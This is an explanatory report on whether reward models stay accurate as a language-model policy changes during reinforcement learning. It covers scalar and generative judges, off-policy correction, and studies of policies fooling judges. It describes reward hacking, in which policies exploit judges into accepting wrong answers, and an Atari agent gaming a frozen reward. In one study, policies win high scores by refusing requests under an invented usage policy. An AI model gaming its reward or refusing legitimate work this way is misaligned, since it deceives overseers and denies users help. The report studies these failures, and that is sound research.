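# Do reward models stay accurate as the policy changes during reinforcement learning? Generative and scalar models compared

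## What does a reward model do during training, and what does it mean for it to stay accurate?

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score higher. Developers use reward models when no program can check a response directly. For example, whether a summary is good or an answer is helpful is a matter of preference, and people cannot rate every response that a training run produces. So developers collect a limited number of judgments from people or a stronger AI system, train a reward model to reproduce them, and then use it in place of the judges.

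A reward model learns from one set of responses, but reinforcement learning then changes the responses it must score. Developers mostly test reward models on static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts and responses with known labels. A reward model that does well on these benchmarks may still be inaccurate on what the language model produces a thousand updates later. It is also unclear whether a reward model's design affects how well it stays accurate. The older design outputs only a number, while newer designs give a judgment in words, and much of the case for the newer designs rests on benchmark scores.

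### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. At each training step, the policy samples one or more responses to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model gives every response a numerical score. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The adjusted policy answers the next batch, and its responses differ because its weights have changed. A single step changes little, but the changes accumulate over training, which ran for up to 1,200 steps in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

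Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write down what the loop maximizes:

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the current policy, and r(x, y) is the reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Some runs set λ to zero. Liu and colleagues did so by default because the penalty brought them no improvement. The true preference enters the expression only through r, which usually stays frozen while the policy changes.

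*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes reward models as going "stale" because developers train them on samples from the initial policy, and the policy's outputs move further from that data as training proceeds. The paper proposes dropping the trained reward model and having an off-the-shelf language model rate each response directly. This removes the dependence on the initial policy's samples, but it does not guarantee that the off-the-shelf model rates later outputs correctly, since its weights do not change during the run either.

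Algorithms differ in how they turn rewards into updates. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. It reinforces a response by the amount its reward exceeds the prediction, and it limits how far one update can go. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and reinforces each according to its reward minus the group's mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. In online direct preference optimization (online DPO), the policy samples two responses, the reward model only picks the better one, and the update raises that response's probability relative to the other's. Best-of-n sampling doesn't update the policy. The policy generates n responses, the reward model selects the highest-scoring one, and the selection becomes stricter as n grows.

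Adding five points to every reward for a given prompt would have no effect on GRPO, online DPO or best-of-n. These methods depend on how the reward model compares responses to the same prompt from the same policy, so researchers measure its accuracy on pairs of responses.

### Scalar models, direct-answer judges and reasoning judges

A scalar reward model, which much of the literature calls discriminative, is a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model's last layer assigns a probability to every possible next token. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, developers replace this layer with a linear projection from the final hidden state (the vector the network has computed by the end of the text) to a single number. The model takes a prompt and a response and outputs this number as the score in one pass.

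The training data are pairs. For a prompt x, a person or a stronger model has preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the two scores into a probability:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The gradient for a pair shrinks as the preferred response's lead grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly or ranks correctly by only a small margin. The loss constrains only the score differences between responses to the same prompt, and only for responses like those in the data.

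A generative reward model keeps the language model's original last layer and gives its judgment as text. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, built two versions for checking solutions to reasoning problems. Their direct-answer judge receives a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Ordinary next-token training teaches it to continue with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones, and the reward is the probability of "Yes". Their reasoning judge writes a rationale that goes through the solution step by step before it answers. The reward is still the probability of "Yes", but it also depends on the rationale. Because rationales can contain mistakes, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 by default and averaged the resulting probabilities.

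One of the paper's examples shows what a rationale can add. In a math problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, less 20% if bought together, and the solution prices the pair at $8 instead of $16. A scalar model gave this solution a score of 0.999 out of 1. The reasoning judge's rationale contained the correct sum, and its averaged score was 0.0015. This example was hand-picked, and a second one, from a set of problems harder than the training data, is less clear-cut. There, the scalar model gave a wrong solution 0.827 and the reasoning judge gave it 0.438.

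Reasoning judges also take more training. Liu and colleagues first trained theirs to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. *S2J* (2025) describes a common outcome reward for training judges with reinforcement learning. The judge receives 1 if its final verdict matches the known label and 0 if not, regardless of the quality of its reasoning.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

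The probability that a judge answers "Yes" can be used directly as a reward, but many judges compare two responses, and the training algorithm needs a reward for each one. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workaround. The current policy generates a reference response by always choosing its most probable next token, and the judge compares each sampled response with this reference. The sampled response's reward is the probability of the token that marks it as better. These probabilities often collapse when the judge reasons before answering.

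Other judges grade on a scale. Lee and colleagues had the judge rate each response from 1 to 10, then used the average of all the ratings, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the most probable rating. Liu and colleagues did the same with a scale from 0 to 9. If a judge puts 60% of its probability on 7 and 40% on 8, the reward is 7.4, so the response scores higher than one rated 7 with certainty.

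Another method has the judge compare every pair of responses in a GRPO group and rewards each response with its share of wins, as in one of the baselines of *Tournament-GRPO* (2026). *IRPM* (2026) points out a drawback, which is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. Eight responses make 28 pairs. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, also note that win rates within a group always sum to the same total. Eight responses share 28 wins whether they are all excellent or all terrible. The average reward therefore stays flat throughout training and cannot show whether the policy is getting better.

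### "Generative" covers two different things

A direct-answer judge, read through its token probabilities, is very nearly a scalar model. A language model computes the raw score of each possible next token as the inner product of the final hidden state h with a vector u that belongs to the token. If almost all the probability falls on "Yes" and "No", then

P(Yes) ≈ σ(⟨u(Yes) − u(No), h⟩)

which is a linear function of the hidden state, exactly what a scalar model computes, passed through a function that preserves order. What remains of the difference is the question appended to the input and the fact that the vectors u come from pretraining.

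Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derived how one training update changes the reward of an unseen response. They found that for the "Yes"-probability model, as for the scalar one, the change depends mainly on the hidden representations. The derivation holds those representations fixed, which real training does not, but their experiments agreed with the result. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, go further and treat a judge that answers "A" or "B" with its first token as a scalar-style model with a Bradley-Terry loss. The comparison is less exact for this judge, because it takes both responses as input at once while a scalar model scores each alone. The judge can therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible for a scalar model.

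The usual classification of reward models does not separate output format from written reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), for instance, counts as generative both models that read a score off the next-token probability and judges that write critiques. If a reasoning judge outperforms a scalar model, either the output format or the written reasoning could be responsible. Comparing reasoning judges with direct-answer judges isolates only the effect of the reasoning, so it bears on scalar models only to the extent that a direct-answer judge is a fair substitute for one.

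### Accuracy is always accuracy on some set of pairs

Reward accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks as the true preference does. In the definition that Razin, Wang and colleagues give, for a prompt x and a distribution D over pairs of responses, it is

acc(r, D) = probability, for a pair {y, y′} drawn from D, that sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(g(x, y) − g(x, y′))

where g is the true reward. For a set of prompts one takes the mean. (Conventions on ties vary: *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* counts a tied score as half right.) D is part of the definition, so "this reward model is 87% accurate" is an incomplete statement until someone names the pairs. A static benchmark fixes D once. During training the relevant D consists of on-policy outputs, meaning responses sampled from the policy as it is at that moment, and it moves with every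 update. The difference between reward accuracy on on-policy outputs at one point in training and at another is accuracy drift.

A reward model's accuracy can fall substantially even when the model itself doesn't change. As a hypothetical example, suppose model A correctly ranks 90% of easy pairs (one response is plainly worse) and 55% of hard pairs (the two are close or the flaw is well hidden). On a benchmark with 90% easy pairs, its accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 55% = 86.5%. Late in training, the policy rarely produces plainly bad responses, and 80% of its pairs are hard, so model A's accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 55% = 62%. Its accuracy falls by 3.5 percentage points for every 10 percentage points of pairs that shift from easy to hard.

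Now add a model B that is worse on easy pairs, at 80%, and better on hard ones, at 70%.

| Pairs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 90% easy | 86.5% | 79% |
| Late policy, 20% easy | 62% | 72% |

The benchmark clearly favours A, but B is the better model for the late policy. The ranking reverses when 60% of the pairs are easy. This reversal may matter when comparing scalar and generative models. Wu and colleagues looked at open models on RM-Bench, a static benchmark that sorts its pairs by difficulty. They found that scalar models did better on the easy pairs and that generative models, which they say reason before giving a verdict, did better on the hard ones. Those models also differ in size and training data, so the pattern is only suggestive.

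Real reward models also change rank depending on which pairs they are tested on. Razin, Wang and colleagues trained several scalar models that differed only in their preference data. The one trained entirely on an existing dataset ranked 76.2% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs sampled from the policy they were about to train. The one trained entirely on the policy's own samples scored 63.0% and 66.0%, respectively. Reinforcement learning had not yet begun, so these gaps were not caused by drift, and a benchmark can miss them even before training starts.

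### Gold-score curves and response-level accuracy

Researchers have two ways to test whether a reward model stays accurate. They can measure the outcome of training by training a policy on the reward model, called the proxy in this setting, and scoring the policy's outputs at intervals with a gold evaluator, which is a stronger model or a rule that stands in for the true preference. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is overoptimizing the proxy. Alternatively, they can take pairs of responses from the policy at several points in training, label them with the gold evaluator, and count how many the reward model ranks correctly.

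Accuracy alone does not determine how the gold score changes during training, because it ignores the size of the differences between rewards. In one experiment, Razin, Wang and colleagues took the gold reward itself and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. The resulting reward was perfectly accurate on any set of pairs, but it raised the gold score more slowly than proxies that misranked at least a third of the policy's pairs, since near-equal rewards give the algorithm a weak training signal. A reward model could also rank 99 pairs in 100 correctly but give an enormous score to one odd kind of response, and the policy would drift towards that kind. Falling accuracy does not necessarily mean that training has begun to do harm, either. At 62%, model A still prefers the better response more often than not, and the gold score may well keep rising.

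The algorithm, the KL penalty, the starting policy and the number of training steps all shape the gold-score curve, along with the reward model. The gold score might level off because the reward model no longer ranks responses well, because its rewards are too close together, or because the policy has reached the limit of its abilities. Only results on the pairs can show which explanation is right.

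Both measurements also inherit the gold evaluator's errors. Some policies that Liu and colleagues trained with reasoning judges earned very high gold scores by refusing the request, citing an invented usage policy, and adding a note that the refusal was appropriate. The gold-score curve for such a run looks like success, and a reward model that shared the gold evaluator's mistake would count as accurate.

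## Why would a reward model become less accurate as the policy changes?

The usual explanation is that the policy's later responses differ from those the reward model was trained on. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), this can make the reward model's scores miscalibrated or easier to exploit. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) raised the same problem for reinforcement learning in general. But unfamiliar inputs don't always cause errors, since some models extrapolate well.

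In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain that when a reward model cannot represent the true preference exactly, the best approximation for the starting policy's responses is generally not the best one for the responses it produces later in training. Their experiments use scalar reward models.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

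Suppose, for example, that a single number x, such as length, describes each response, and that the response's true quality is 10x − x², which rises until x = 5 and then falls. Suppose also that the reward model can only be a straight line.

The starting policy writes responses with x from 1 to 4, whose true qualities are 9, 16, 21 and 24. The best-fitting line is 5x + 5. It misses each value by 1 and ranks all six pairs correctly, so a test on new responses from the same policy would show perfect accuracy. Because the line slopes upward, reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards higher x. Once the policy writes responses with x from 6 to 9, the true qualities are 24, 21, 16 and 9, and the line ranks every pair wrongly. A line refitted to these responses has a slope of −5 and ranks every pair correctly.

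The table follows the original line as the policy moves. It counts a tie in true quality as half right.

| Policy's responses | Line's average score | True average quality | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 to 4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 100% |
| x = 2 to 5 | 22.5 | 21.5 | 100% |
| x = 3 to 6 | 27.5 | 23.5 | 75% |
| x = 4 to 7 | 32.5 | 23.5 | 25% |
| x = 5 to 8 | 37.5 | 21.5 | 0% |
| x = 6 to 9 | 42.5 | 17.5 | 0% |

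Accuracy starts to fall while quality is still rising. By the end, quality is back where it started, but the line's score has more than doubled. More data from the starting policy would not have helped, because fitting a million responses spread evenly over x = 1 to 4 gives the same line as fitting four responses.

### The best fit depends on the policy

Ackermann and colleagues make the same argument for reward models in general. Write π₀ for the starting policy and πₜ for the policy after t updates, and let θ stand for the reward model's weights. Lₜ(θ) is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over pairs of responses that πₜ produces, with labels from the true preference. Let θ₀ be the weights with the lowest loss on the starting policy's pairs, and θₜ those with the lowest loss on the current policy's pairs. Then

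Lₜ(θ₀) ≥ Lₜ(θₜ)

Ordinary reward-model training estimates θ₀, but updating the current policy requires θₜ. More preference pairs from the starting policy only bring the estimate closer to θ₀. According to Ackermann and colleagues, θ₀ and θₜ are typically equal only at the first training step. The resulting error carries over into the policy's updates, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data and unlimited reinforcement learning.

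Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification. Covariate shift means that the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Here the policy's responses change, while people's preference between any two given responses does not. A model is misspecified if no setting of its weights reproduces the true relation. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) traces the analysis to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

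This argument holds only if the reward model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the preference exactly. If it could, the same weights would be best for every policy and the two sides of the inequality would be equal. In the example, a quadratic fitted to x = 1 to 4 recovers 10x − x² and is also correct at x = 9. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves more generally that, for a large class of problems in which the model can represent the truth, ordinary fitting on the old data finds the best predictor for the new data, and no method has a better worst-case error rate.

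Even a model that can represent the true relationship may extrapolate badly from limited data. Suppose each quality rating in the example has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A quadratic fitted to one rating at each of x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a standard error of about 1 at x = 4 and about 21 at x = 9. With 10,000 ratings at each point, the standard error at x = 9 falls to 0.2. More labels from the starting policy therefore make the quadratic's predictions at x = 9 accurate, but they don't correct the line's. A real training run could have both problems, and a drop in accuracy alone would not be enough to tell which one caused it.

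The inequality also does not show how large the gap is or whether it affects rankings. A reward model could have a higher loss than the best one because its scores are too close together, yet rank every pair the same way. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives an upper limit on the error. The limit combines the reward model's error on its own training distribution with a coefficient that grows as the policy's outputs move away from that distribution. The straight line's error grows similarly, from 1 at x = 4 to 41 at x = 9. A reward model's actual error may be much lower than the upper limit.

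### Reweighting old comparisons

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses, which is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the original comparisons and give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. They call the method Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). For a pair with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the importance weight is

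w = [πₜ(y⁺) · πₜ(y⁻)] / [π₀(y⁺) · π₀(y⁻)]

where π(y) is the probability that a policy gives response y to the prompt. The probability that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. If each old pair's loss is multiplied by w, the average over old pairs equals Lₜ in expectation, so minimizing it aims at θₜ. This requires π₀ to give every response that πₜ might produce some chance of appearing. Language models satisfy this condition in principle because they never assign a token a probability of exactly zero.

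Reweighting can't work in the straight-line example as it stands, because the starting policy never produces a response above x = 4. Suppose instead that it produces each of x = 1 to 4 with probability 24% and each of x = 6 to 9 with probability 1%, and that the later policy has these probabilities reversed. An unweighted line fitted to the starting policy's responses has a slope of +2.6. If each response is weighted by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, the slope becomes −2.6, and the line ranks all the pairs from x = 6 to 9 correctly.

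But this correction relies on very little data. Only 1.6 of every 1,000 old pairs have both responses in the 6-to-9 range. Each of these pairs gets a weight of 24 × 24 = 576, so on average they carry 92% of the total weight. A sample with none of them would give a very different fit.

The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove depends on the largest weight. With probability at least 1 − δ,

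Lₜ(θ̃) − Lₜ(θₜ) ≤ 4W·R + W·C·√((2/N)·ln(2/δ))

Here θ̃ is the reweighted fit, N is the number of pairs, W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible loss on a pair, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reward model's score differences could match random labels on N pairs. Both terms shrink to zero as N grows, provided the reward model's parameters are bounded. The reweighted model then approaches its best possible fit for the current policy, though it still can't represent the true preference.

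Suppose δ is 5% and all rewards lie between −2.5 and 2.5, which limits the loss to about 5. With the 278,496 pairs used in the experiments, the second term is 0.026 when W = 1 and 14.8 when W = 576. Since 14.8 is larger than any possible loss, the bound guarantees nothing when W = 576.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, the number of samples needed for accurate reweighting is roughly e raised to the KL divergence between the two distributions. By that rule, 278,496 pairs are enough for a KL divergence of about 12.5 between the distributions of pairs, or about 6 per response. Ackermann and colleagues plot some of their runs on a KL axis that extends to 80, where exact reweighting would be infeasible.

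They therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a small power, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes as a standard way to stabilize the method. A power of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and a power of 0 makes them all equal. The language-model experiments cap each weight at 10 and then raise it to the power of 0.001, so no pair can receive a weight above 1.0023. A pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still gets a weight of about 0.90. These experiments therefore minimize a loss much closer to the ordinary loss than to the one in the theorem.

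### Results on summarization and chatbot tasks

Ackermann and colleagues measured reward accuracy only in a toy problem, where the policy chooses a point on a plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The true reward has many peaks, so a network this small cannot represent it. The reward model was accurate on the starting policy's samples, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then declined. Retraining with full, unflattened weights after every 200,000 samples made the reward model more accurate near the current policy. The policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stagnated. This is good evidence that the mechanism can operate, although the problem was designed to produce it.

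The language-model experiments measured only the final policies. The tasks were TL;DR, which asks for summaries of Reddit posts, and a version of the AlpacaFarm chatbot dataset restricted to short texts. The starting policy generated pairs of responses, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the gold evaluator, labelled them. A scalar proxy, usually the same size as the policy, learned from these labels. OCRM retrained the proxy after every 100,000 training samples, with no new labels or responses.

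The table gives the share of responses that the gold evaluator scored above the dataset's reference response. DPO trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. WPO is a version of DPO that weights pairs by their probability under the current policy. RLP-SPG retrains the reward model on new policy outputs with automatically generated labels. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models.

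| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.8% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 39.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| WPO | 47.0% | 77.1% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 10.9% | 64.5% |
| PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
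| RLP-SPG | 57.1% | 72.8% | – | – | 23.6% | 60.8% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 71.4% | 87.7% | 63.4% | 78.6% | 25.3% | 68.5% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

OCRM with three rounds beat every baseline in all six settings. It led PPO and GRPO by 9 to 28 percentage points on TL;DR, but by only about 3 on AlpacaFarm. Every setting had a single run except Pythia 1B on TL;DR, where the standard deviation over three runs was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for OCRM. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold evaluator for both labelling and evaluation, the win rate was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with OCRM.

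It is less clear that a more accurate reward model caused these gains. OCRM also changes the KL penalty at each round to keep the policy close to its most recent version instead of the starting policy. Ackermann and colleagues tested this change alone, keeping the original reward model, in a single run of Pythia 1B on TL;DR. The win rate rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, so the new penalty alone produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The remaining 4.2 points are hard to distinguish from the variation between runs. Weakening the original KL penalty also helped PPO, but not enough to match OCRM.

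The experiments also lack a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights but otherwise leaves OCRM unchanged. This comparison matters because the flattened weights were already nearly equal. Powers between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.4%, with no clear trend. The theory favours retraining after every policy update, but less frequent retraining worked better in practice. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the critic, which they reset at each round, needs time to become accurate again.

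Even strong importance weights might have little effect in a large network. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested weights that made one class of training examples count up to 256 times as much as another. The weights affected classifiers early in training, but after enough passes through the data, the results were mostly indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small follow-up, reached the same conclusion. Stopping training early or penalizing large network parameters can preserve some of the effect. A failed reweighting experiment would therefore not refute the misspecification argument, and the OCRM results on language models support it only weakly.

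### Would a generative reward model fit better?

The inequality also applies to generative reward models, since the weights θ could belong to a direct-answer judge or a reasoning judge. If no setting of those weights reproduces the true preference, the best judge for early responses will generally differ from the best judge for later ones. Nobody fitted an off-the-shelf judge to the starting policy's responses, so it may not be most accurate at the start, but reinforcement learning still favours the responses it overrates.

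The accuracy a judge loses depends on how far its best fit is from the true preference. Gogolashvili and colleagues argue that a model with more capacity can fit the true preference more closely and is therefore more robust to a shift in its inputs. Generative models might have an advantage if keeping the original output layer makes better use of what the network learned in pretraining. But scalar models start from the same pretrained networks, and a direct-answer judge is nearly a scalar model.

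Written reasoning is a stronger reason to expect a difference, because it lets the model work out intermediate results before scoring a response. In the example, a reasoning judge might be able to fit a curve where a scalar model fits a line, but it might also apply the same mistaken rule at greater length. The theory doesn't determine which will happen, so the claim that generative models misfit less is an empirical hypothesis.

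Results on static benchmarks give some support to the idea that generative reward models generalize better than scalar ones. *GRAM* (2025) compared one model of each type on 1,000 held-out pairs from their training dataset and on 3,000 pairs from RewardBench, which is built from other data. The scalar model did better on the held-out pairs, and the generative model did better on RewardBench. *GRAM* treats reasoning as an optional addition to a generative model, so the advantage on RewardBench may not depend on reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, states that generative models generalize more robustly but cites only one paper for the claim.

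*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) introduces LatentRM, which generates reasoning and passes it to a scalar model that produces the score. LatentRM averaged 82.8% on RM-Bench and 72.1% on PPE Correctness, two static benchmarks outside its training distribution, and outperformed a generative reward model. The paper also found that ordinary scalar models lost accuracy outside their training distribution. If the result holds more widely, written reasoning may matter more than whether the verdict is text or a number.

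These benchmarks test a different kind of shift from the one in reinforcement learning. Their responses come from other datasets and models, and nobody selected them for scoring well with the reward model under test. A policy in training moves towards high scores, including mistaken ones, just as the policy in the example moved past x = 5 because the line kept rising. This happened in an Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce. Researchers froze a fully trained scalar reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score under the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed.

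## How far does accuracy fall when it is measured on the policy's own outputs?

Ackermann and colleagues measured reward accuracy during training only in their toy problem. Several 2026 studies have independent labels for a language model's responses throughout training, mostly on tasks such as math, where a program can check the final answer. The policy trains on scores from a judge that doesn't see the answer key, and the researchers then use the key to count the judge's mistakes.

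The results range from no visible decline to judges that accept almost every wrong answer. Most of them concern generative reward models.

### Direct-answer judges and wrong math answers

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger solved 61%. The reward came from a frozen direct-answer judge, which received a problem and a solution but no reference answer, and classified the final answer as correct or incorrect. Wang combined the policies with eight judges in 12 pairings, called cells, and trained each for 150 to 250 GRPO steps without a KL penalty.

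For each cell, Wang set an acceptance threshold before training so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that score at or above this threshold. Since the judges already accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers at the start, Wang also calculated a "fooled fraction":

fooled fraction = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

A judge's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The fooled fraction is (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀), where FPR₀ is the rate before training. It is 0 if the rate hasn't changed and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer. With the Qwen2.5-7B judge and the 0.5B policy, the rate was 0.161 before training and 0.47 in steps 101 to 150, so the fooled fraction was (0.47 − 0.161) / (1 − 0.161) = 0.37. Out of every 100 wrong answers, the judge rejected about 84 before training and 53 in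 those steps.

This was the smallest rise in the study. The table lists every cell, from least to most fooled. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. It is the same as reward accuracy on right-wrong pairs, except that the two answers can come from different problems.

| Judge | Policy | Starting AUC | FPR at start | FPR, steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction | Policy's held-out accuracy, start → step 150 |
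|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.161 | 0.47 | 0.374 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.218 | 0.54 | 0.414 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.359 | 0.78 | 0.654 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.282 | 0.76 | 0.673 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.539 | 0.91 | 0.802 | 0.61 → 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.265 | 0.86 | 0.816 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
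| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.450 | 0.91 | 0.834 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.268 | 0.89 | 0.853 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.555 | 0.98 | 0.965 | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.449 | 0.99 | 0.975 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.547 | 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.61 → 0.465 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.430 | 0.99 | 0.989 | 0.33 → 0.02 |

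Judges that were more accurate before training were usually fooled less. The rank correlation between starting AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The true uncertainty is greater because the cells share judges and policies, so they are not independent. Starting AUC also leaves a lot unexplained. With the 0.5B policy, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and OLMo-2-7B all started between 0.829 and 0.844, but their fooled fractions ranged from 0.67 to 0.85. The correlation may not hold for judges fine-tuned to check answers, because policies still exploited more accurate verifiers in work by Huang and colleagues that Wang cites.

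To predict the outcome for new judges, Wang then screened eight candidate measurements on the first eight cells and selected the calibration slope, which mostly reflects the scale of the judge's raw scores. Wang fixed the predictions before training the 0.5B policy against three new judges. Ranking the judges by slope put two of the three pairs in the correct order, and ranking them by AUC put all three. But a random guess puts three judges in the right order one time in six, so the test was inconclusive.

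The study originally asked whether a policy takes longer to fool a judge that is much more capable than it is. In two comparisons that Wang specified in advance, the policy fooled the judge sooner in the cell with the larger capability gap, in one case 3.5 times sooner. This is evidence against the idea that the gap determines how quickly the judge is fooled, but 12 cells were too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's AUC.

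The false positives were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. For example, the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. In a sample of 220 accepted answers, the first error was a wrong approach in 127 cases and an arithmetic slip in 54.

The policies did not get noticeably better at math. Averaged over runs, no cell gained more than 4 percentage points on the held-out problems at any evaluation, but the judges accepted more of the policy's answers in all 11 cells where Wang recorded the acceptance rate. Wang doesn't call the result overoptimization, since there was no clear initial improvement to lose.

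Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward to test whether the judges had caused the lack of progress. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' errors are a likely reason it made no progress when they supplied the reward. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so it might not have improved much in 150 steps under any reward. This control had only two runs per policy.

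The main cells had two to four runs each, and results varied between runs. With the Qwen2.5-7B judge and the 0.5B policy, the fooled fraction reached 0.5 in one of four runs, at step 119. The answer checker also misread some correct answers, which accounted for 12 of 50 sampled false positives with the same judge and the 1.5B policy. A more lenient check lowers that cell's fooled fraction from 0.41 to 0.37 and barely changes the others.

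### Runs with little visible decline

A judge's false-positive rate can rise even if it ranks responses as accurately as before. Suppose that wrong answers score 0.5, correct ones score 0.7, and the threshold is 0.6. If all scores later rise by 0.2, the false-positive rate goes from 0 to 100%, but the rankings and GRPO's updates stay the same. A uniform rise in scores can't fully explain the results for Wang's weakest judges, because the policies trained with them lost most of their accuracy. It could explain much of the increase in false positives for the Qwen2.5-7B judge.

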